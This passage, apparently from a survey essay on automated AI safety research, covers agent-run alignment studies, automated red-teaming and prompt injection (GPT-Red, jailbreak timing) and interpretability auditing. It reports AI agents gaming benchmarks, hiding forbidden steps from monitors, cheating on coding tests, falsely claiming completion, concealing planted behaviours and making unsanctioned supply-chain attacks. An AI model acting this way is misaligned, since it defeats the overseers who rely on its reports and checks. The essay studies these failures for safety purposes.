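Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers earned $150.

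But the human researchers submitted written plans for the study team to carry out and never saw results they could use to revise them, whereas the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring rule puts untested plans at a particular disadvantage, because the total is zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. A researcher who had been able to run a first version might have fixed that in an afternoon.

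The paper suggests a division of labour rather than a direct contest, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. The content of the ideas supports that reading. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both centred on training the model towards its own honest answers so that pressure from a user no longer changed them. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. The agents were mostly searching thoroughly through ideas that people had already had, which is useful work that people rarely have time for.

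Human ideas didn't help the agents much. Thirty teams that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

### Cheating in the second study

After each run, Claude models read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, to look for cheating. They found it in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score from noise. In ten, an agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden step from the monitor that approved its code. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

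The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The agents in this study weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### An early trial on a frontier model

In both main experiments, a strong model worked on much weaker ones, but plans for automated alignment need each generation of AI to help align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by having Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training, before most of Anthropic's alignment training.

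In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and achieved 65% of the possible improvement, as measured with Petri across the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

This is an impressive result for 60 hours of work, but it doesn't mean that Sonnet 5 did nine-tenths of the job of aligning Opus 4.8. Anthropic's training has to deal with many problems outside these ten, such as political bias. The 65% is also a score on the measure that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, and the April study showed how misleading such a score can be. The checkpoint had already received some training on alignment-related data. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which might well bring back bad behavior.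 Sonnet 5 was also only slightly less capable than the model it was training, scoring 156 against 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

### Convincing but wrong

Between the two studies, in May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They warned that agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even without sabotaging anything. That risk depends on how well people can judge the agents' work.

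Raising the performance gap recovered (PGR) is a crisp task because anyone can check the number. Some fuzzy tasks are also easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The warning is about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because people misjudge them in systematic ways.

Alignment research can't avoid tasks of this kind. Since nobody can safely run the real test on a powerful model, researchers rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how far these results apply to the powerful model, which no benchmark can determine.

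Human researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that reviewers will have more trouble finding the errors in AI research. One reason is that developers train AI on human approval. Suppose that an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers notice 80. Training on the reviewers' verdicts teaches the agent to avoid all but ten of the errors they notice, but gives it no reason to avoid the other 20. The work is now better, with 30 errors in total. Reviewers find only ten of them and conclude that the agent has become far more reliable. Yet 20 errors still get past them, and these now make up two-thirds of the total. Bowkis and colleagues think that continued training could also make the remaining errors harder to spot.

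AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers will also have much more material to check, probably in a hurry, and eventually some arguments may be too hard for anyone to follow. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests that already show problems on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding problems, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. People currently catch most of these errors.

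Science has always contained errors and has corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on this kind of correction, because the experiment that exposes the mistake might be the release of a misaligned AI. Their argument is strong for the final decision to deploy a model, but weaker for the individual studies behind that decision, since other researchers can repeat many of them on less capable models before anyone relies on them.

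### Ten studies that share an assumption

Even if every study is sound, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. The combined evidence is very strong if the papers are independent, but if they all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, their conclusions may all be wrong too.

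Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that people initially think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Each study has a 50% chance of missing a scheming model, and a model that isn't scheming always passes. If L is the chance that a scheming model would pass every study, the probability that a model which has passed them all is scheming is

0.2 × L ÷ (0.2 × L + 0.8)

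For ten independent studies, L is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. The probability of scheming falls to 0.024%, or about 1 in 4,100.

Suppose all the studies rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. A scheming model passes every study if the assumption is false, and passes each one 44.4% of the time if it is true. Each study alone still misses a scheming model half the time, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.5. But L for ten studies is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444¹⁰, which is just over 0.1, so the probability of scheming is 2.4%, or about 1 in 41.

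| Studies passed | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.000024% | 2.4% |

Treating the ten studies as independent would understate the risk by a factor of 100. The last row matters most for automated research, because agents could easily produce another ten studies of the same kind, which would make the assessment look much stronger without changing the real risk. One more study that was no better than the others but didn't depend on the assumption would cut the risk from 2.4% to about 1.2%.

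In practice, people wouldn't know which assumptions the studies shared. Copies of one AI agent have the same weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and researchers in a field tend to use the same methods. People could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents run a small number of new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research, so that people have less to read and combine.

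### What benchmarks can settle

Chen and colleagues replied to this argument directly. In the original version of their paper, they called their problem comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they refer instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" and describe the methods as "largely preserving" the models' abilities rather than "preserving" them.

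The reply is good but limited. With a fixed set of benchmarks and a hidden test, an agent can't succeed just by writing a persuasive paper, so Bowkis and colleagues' worry about errors that please reviewers applies much less here.

The revision was right to drop "objective", though. People chose the benchmarks and decided, after inspecting about 25 examples from each, that they measured the right thing. Language models graded the answers on some of them. Claude models also proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and both ran and graded the Petri audits. If these models share a blind spot, several of the checks could miss the same problem, much like the ten studies above.

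The reply also leaves out Bowkis and colleagues' main question, which is what can be inferred from good scores about a much more capable model that may know when it is being tested. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They add that some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or appear only in the newest models. Others may appear only after an agent has been working for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas if each takes 30 minutes, but not if each takes a week. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities, which agrees with Wehner's forecast.

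Anthropic suggests that if agents working on crisp tasks found weak-to-strong methods that worked in every field, developers could use them to train AI on fuzzy tasks, which people judge badly, with people as the weak teachers. But calculating PGR requires the score of a student trained on correct labels, and nobody has those for the hardest questions in alignment. Developers would have to infer from success on other tasks that the method had worked on these questions, which is itself a fuzzy judgement.

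### Which safety research is available now

AI agents can already search for ways to reduce a known failure if people have several good benchmarks for it and keep another one hidden. AI has reached the help threshold for this kind of work. The methods work on small open models and, in one trial, on a frontier model that was still in training. Anthropic has published the software so that other developers can use it. But it says automated alignment training "could become practical in the near term", so this training isn't yet a routine part of making a model safe.

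Neither study tested agents on experimental research that has no single score to measure success, such as finding out why a model behaves as it does. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this kind of research because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Agents that can run hundreds of experiments unaided are probably already useful assistants for it, though people would still need to choose the questions and check the conclusions.

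There is no comparable evidence that AI can decide which failures to look for, whether a benchmark measures what it should, or whether the evidence as a whole shows that a new model is safe to deploy. A developer that wanted to hand alignment research over to AI would need the most help with these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to measure progress on them. Researchers could give agents questions that experts can answer but the agents' supervisors can't, or finished research projects whose results the agents haven't seen. They could also have one AI hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many errors reviewers find with another AI's help.

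## Whether automated red-teaming keeps up with new models

AI should become good at red-teaming early because an attack on a model either succeeds or fails. But a system that easily breaks one model may rarely break the next, and developers then have to work out whether the new model is more robust or the attacker is too weak to find its flaws.

### How the loop works

The attacks that matter most here are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, and prompt injections. A prompt injection is indirect when an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read, and direct when a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

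Automated red-teaming usually involves an attacker model, a target model and a judge model. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the target leak private data, and writes an attempt. The judge scores the target's response, and the attacker uses this feedback to write a better attempt. After a number of rounds, the developer trains the target to resist the attacks that worked, and the cycle can begin again.

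The attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. A patient attacker cares about the second rate, which is never lower than the first and can be much higher. For example, if each attempt has an independent 4% chance of working, someone who tries 15 times has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96¹⁵). The true figure is usually lower because real attempts aren't independent, since some situations are much easier to exploit than others.

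*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red-teaming system, trained by reinforcement learning, that OpenAI uses to look for flaws in its browser agent so that staff can fix them before criminals exploit them.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

How well automated red-teaming works depends on how capable the attacking and target models are. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), testing more than 600 pairs drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers first removed the attackers' refusal training, because models that have it tend to decline to attack.

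Each attacker used four published methods that imitate human testers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers kept the best method's result for each pair of attacker and target. A judge not used in the attacks decided which attempts had succeeded. The quality of the judge used during the attacks mattered little: a better one was more reliable at picking out the most promising attempt, but it didn't help the attacker produce more successful ones.

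More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They were also harder to break. Attack success declined slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, then dropped sharply once the target scored higher.

Panfilov and colleagues describe this with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Their median relation across targets is

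gap = logit(attacker's exam score) − logit(target's exam score)

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the two scores are equal, the predicted success rate is 31%. The table gives the predicted rate for other cases. The researchers assume that a human tester would score 89.8%.

| Case | Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally capable models | 62% | 62% | 31% |
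| Newer attacker, same target | 80% | 62% | 68% |
| Much newer attacker, same target | 90% | 62% | 90% |
| Human tester, weaker target | 89.8% | 80% | 64% |
| Human tester, stronger target | 89.8% | 95% | 11% |
| Human tester, much stronger target | 89.8% | 98% | 2% |

The researchers expect human testers to become steadily less effective once models surpass them in general ability. If testers fail to break such a model, their failure is weaker evidence that nobody else can. Models already deployed also become easier to break as attackers improve, even if the models themselves haven't changed. The researchers therefore want companies to retest their existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

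Four early models in Meta's Llama series were exceptions to this relation. They were far harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training, which also led the Llama 2 models to refuse some harmless requests. Exam scores are also a crude measure of attacking skill. Attack success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science parts of the exam than on the science and engineering parts, perhaps because jailbreaking resembles persuasion. A developer could also train a model specifically to attack, and its exam score would then understate its skill. Panfilov and colleagues left this possibility open, but noted that existing attackers of that kind often did poorly against newer targets.

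The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives evidence that a target's capability is a poor guide to its robustness. In a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into defences.

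These results conflict less than they seem to. Developers differ greatly in how hard they work on defences, which could easily hide an effect of capability in comparisons across many companies. The Llama exceptions suggest that this effort can matter more than capability, so developers can't rely on greater capability alone to make a model resist attacks.

### Training an attacker and its targets together

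In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a specialised attacker of the kind that the exam-based relation might not cover. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how the company trained it by adversarial self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models learn by competing with each other. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The training system gives a defender an ordinary task, such as researching a question online, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal.
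2. GPT-Red may change one thing the defender will read, such as a single search result, or a few unimportant files.
3. It tries drafts on the defender, sees what happens and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks give it no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider couldn't reach.
5. The defender works on its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
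6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to finish its task because otherwise it could win by refusing to do anything. As either side improves, the other gets harder practice. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one. Later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking almost every version of the defender, so they weren't just adapting to their latest opponent.

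The number of defenders also mattered. The attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks against a single defender, but against several with different strengths, it had to look for the weaknesses of each.

OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power as it does for a production model's reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI's superalignment team had reportedly struggled to get computing power, so the company had become much more willing to fund at least one kind of safety tool. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because customers have little use for an agent that strangers can hijack.

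To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated an earlier public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red hadn't trained on the competition's scenarios. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human testers.

Part of that lead probably comes from repeated attempts. GPT-5.5, without any special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it had to write an attack without testing it on the target. It did much better when it could test drafts first. Training as an attacker improved results further, especially on difficult problems. In another test, on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones, but then stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

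Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the comparison doesn't show GPT-Red is better than human testers in general, since people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it misses. In this test, people had already chosen the scenarios and the goals.

GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a deployed system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to sharply cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

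### How much sturdier GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the recreated competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI reports a success rate of 0.05% for direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions. On one difficult class of direct injection, the defence rate rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no sign that the model had become safer merely by refusing legitimate requests.

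All but the last of these figures come from the attacker that helped train the model, and the last concerns a kind of attack that an early version of that attacker discovered. Tests on attacks kept out of training are more informative. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back at least one dataset from each area, and the whole area of agentic coding. Defence rates on these tests ranged from just above 50% to 89%. This is considerable progress on attacks selected for their difficulty, but nearly half of the attacks still worked in the test with the lowest rate.

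GPT-Red's threat model, the set of things it assumes an attacker can do, is also narrow. The attacker can usually alter one tool response or a small group of files, whereas a determined criminal might control several websites or spend weeks building a false history that makes a later request look normal. GPT-Red also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored 0.910 on defence against prompt injections through search results and function calls, up from 0.697 for GPT-5.4. But its resistance to jailbreaks over several turns of conversation was about the same as GPT-5.5's, so robustness to one kind of attack evidently doesn't bring robustness to another.

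In a separate programme, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to 80 years on a single chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. It used the results mainly to improve the safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that monitor for dangerous activity.

UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6 before its release. Penligent, a security website that summarises OpenAI's account of these tests, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round, some within hours. Even a very large automated search had therefore left flaws that outside experts could find quickly. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks it learned about, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

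### How long experts need

UK AISI has also measured how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. In tests six months apart, it attacked two leading systems to get answers about biological misuse. The first jailbreak took 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. A novice would presumably need far longer.

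This is good evidence that defences can improve quickly when developers work on them, but UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Biological misuse is also one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful categories. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems from other developers. People can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether.

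No later figure is directly comparable. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that took some hours were about hacking, so their timing can't show whether biological safeguards have become stronger or weaker since 2025.

Expert hours may also become a poor measure of security as attackers automate. In February 2026 UK AISI published a technique that automatically produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can search for jailbreaks, the computing power an attacker needs may matter more than the hours a person would need.

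### What happened with the next model

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ten weeks after the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company continued to use the GPT-Red approach, and that the defence rate against indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

A test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, shows a smaller gain. It used 1,810 attacks from the company's public competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold improvement. Counting 15 attempts together makes the gain look smaller, but probably not by much. If the attempts were independent, the failure rates per attempt would be 2.1% and 0.6%, an improvement of about three and a half times.

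Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on this test, and OpenAI published the result, so the test isn't fully independent. But its attacks didn't come from OpenAI's training programme, so it better indicates what an outside attacker could do. The most likely explanation for the different results is that training against one attacker helps most against attacks like that attacker's.

Astra also improved at resisting jailbreaks, where GPT-5.6 had made little progress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's refusal rates were still high in a separate set of jailbreak tests, where half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

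### What has to happen before release

For red-teaming to protect people from the start, developers need a good enough attacker, access to the new model and time to act on what they find.

The attacker has to be roughly as capable as the target, or have enough special training to make up the difference. Otherwise, a low success rate could mean either that the target is robust or that the attacker is weak. A developer always has one equally capable attacker, the new model itself. However, turning a model into a specialist like GPT-Red took about as much computing power as a production model's reinforcement learning, so the specialist is likely to be a generation behind, as GPT-Red was when it attacked GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested Astra with its latest internal attackers, which reduces this problem. A model used to attack its own successor might also underperform on purpose, a risk that Panfilov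 and colleagues mention briefly.

A company can run its own automated attacker as soon as there is something to test, but outside testers need permission. OpenAI has given UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for biological misuse. This access lets testers examine each layer of defence separately. If outside testers have to wait until release, criminals can start looking for weaknesses at the same time.

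Developers also need to finish the work before the release date:

time to find flaws + time to retrain + time to retest ≤ time from first testable version to release

One round of red-teaming is rarely enough, because a fix may not hold against a slightly different attack. Suppose a full round takes three weeks. In the ten weeks between GPT-5.6 and Astra, a developer would have time for three rounds. If AI research doubled the pace of releases but red-teaming went no faster, the developer would have time for only one.

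Some repairs are much quicker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take over a user's session, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Those attacks relied partly on conventional software flaws, which engineers can patch without retraining a model. Strengthening Astra's protections took several weeks, and the time condition held in that case because OpenAI was willing to delay parts of its development and release.

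Red-teaming continues after a model's release because attackers improve too. UK AISI puts open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and in 2026 it found a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks. So about half a year after a frontier model comes out, anyone can download an attacker about as capable. By Panfilov and colleagues' relation, such an attacker would succeed about 31% of the time against a model with typical safety training. The developer therefore has about half a year to strengthen the model again or replace it. OpenAI says it runs automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use. But nobody can recall or patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

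UK AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It thinks they can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but most criminals can't yet use it. Red-teaming can lengthen this period, but the period only helps if people use it to work on other protections.

OpenAI can run GPT-Red on each new model with almost no delay. Other developers can't use it, because OpenAI keeps it internal so that criminals can't exploit its skills. This is a sensible precaution with a model trained to attack, but every other company has to build its own red-teaming model or go without. Some systems still fall to simple jailbreaks, which suggests that some developers are far behind.

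A perfect score against outside attackers wouldn't show that a model behaves well when nobody is attacking it. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which compromise software that other people depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-Red's training rewards it for making a model obey an outsider, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal such tendencies, which alignment auditing is meant to find.

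## Whether interpretability and auditing tools keep up

An alignment auditor can question a model, but a deceptive model could simply lie, so developers would also like to examine its internal computations.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years there would be an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Even five years would mean 2030, about three years after the AI he most wanted to use it on might arrive. He hoped export controls on chips would give democracies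 a lead of a year or two, some of which they could use to advance interpretability.

### What the tools do

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. These encode the information the model uses to choose its next token, but people can't read them directly. Most interpretability tools are attempts to translate them.

A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks an activation down into a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as hesitation or AI regulation. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the dictionary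 covered at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

Steering vectors change activations as well as reading them. Researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and compute

v = average of (activation on the honest text − activation on the dishonest text)

Researchers replace the model's activation h with h + αv while it generates a new answer, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. An auditor can then compare the steered answer with the unsteered one.

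Two newer tools produce plain language. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations, for instance whether the model represents its situation as a test. A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need a question. It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make an accurate reconstruction possible, and researchers measure success as

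1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report scores of 0.6 to 0.8 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The descriptions still contain invented details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

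Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests a model only through its behavior. An auditor model receives a short scenario and acts it out with the target model over many turns, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target calls. Petri then scores each transcript for how concerning or strange it is.

### Looking for planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much interpretability and auditing tools help an AI agent find hidden behaviours. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some of these, such as flattering every user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one copy subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else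 normally.

The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

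| What the investigator had besides chat | Does it use the target's internals? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Varied raw text for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Varied openings for the target's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

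In the three best tools, a second AI model writes many different inputs, the target responds to each, and the investigator reads the results. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone (34.5% to 35.0%).

The five internal tools helped on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. Average success on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the tools. One of the five, honesty steering, did 11 points worse than chat alone, while the other four averaged about 51%. The best external tool reached 86.6%.

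This advantage disappeared on harder targets. With models trained on example conversations, success stayed at about 34%. With stronger concealment training, the internal tools made the investigator worse on average, by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. The best external tool also had trouble with conversation-trained models, and its results imply a success rate of only about 31% on them. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 points better.

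Nobody knows which of these groups most resembles a future frontier model that is hiding something. All 56 could be easier than the real case, because narrow training leaves traces that researchers can read, whereas a behaviour that arose during ordinary training might be more diffuse. The scoring is also generous, since nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. And the investigator started from the premise that there was something to find, whereas the auditor of a real model has to decide whether there is a problem at all.

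But Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the best investigator available, and a stronger agent might do much better with the same tools.

### The tool-to-agent gap

During development, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether their tools' output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check didn't help the investigator. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it.

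The agent may not use the tool, or may use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue raw text, it never did. When it could choose how the target's answer began, it often picked words the target would probably have used anyway.

A tool can also distract the investigating agent. Agents with Petri summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as those with only chat, and half of them asked about ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They detected one model's deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with only chat, but detected another model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agents then pursued these false leads.

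Finally, the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

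These losses compound. Suppose an agent uses a tool in half of its runs, the tool shows the crucial evidence in 80% of those, and the agent interprets that evidence correctly 60% of the time. The tool then leads to the answer in only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24% of runs, although it would score 80% if tested alone.

The tools sometimes made a large difference. On one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with two of the external tools. For the model that praises Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped, but prompting the model to write the user's next message led to success in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker concealment training.

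### What Anthropic has found inside its own models

The best evidence for internal tools comes from Anthropic's audits of its own models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders, whose descriptions of the model's internal activations suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the tool's descriptions indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection.

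The tool's most important use may be to reveal when a model treats a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers take 50 random tokens from a response, generate a description for each, and flag the transcript if any description indicates awareness of a test. For Opus 4.6, this method flagged 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding actions, where the model never voiced suspicion. It flagged under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

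Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness, fell when they steered it away, and stayed level or fell when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. Simpler probes had already found unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview.

This is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but the percentages are arbitrary. Even if each of the 50 descriptions per transcript had only a 0.1% chance of being a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the method would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% of transcripts. It can also miss cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own statements did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the method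 to compare tests.

They also tried the natural-language autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. The model did whatever it expected the system scoring its answers to favour, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An agent without access to the training data identified the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools. But the autoencoder began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its starting weights already reflected the training that had planted the aim. When the agent could search the documents that had introduced the aim, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

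In these cases internal tools helped Anthropic diagnose its models, but the results did not by themselves settle whether a model was safe to release. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic uses such tools in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 (system cards are the safety reports that developers publish with their models). Anthropic applies them to questions that nobody can settle by other means, such as whether the model was silently reasoning about its grader. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust them.

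### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

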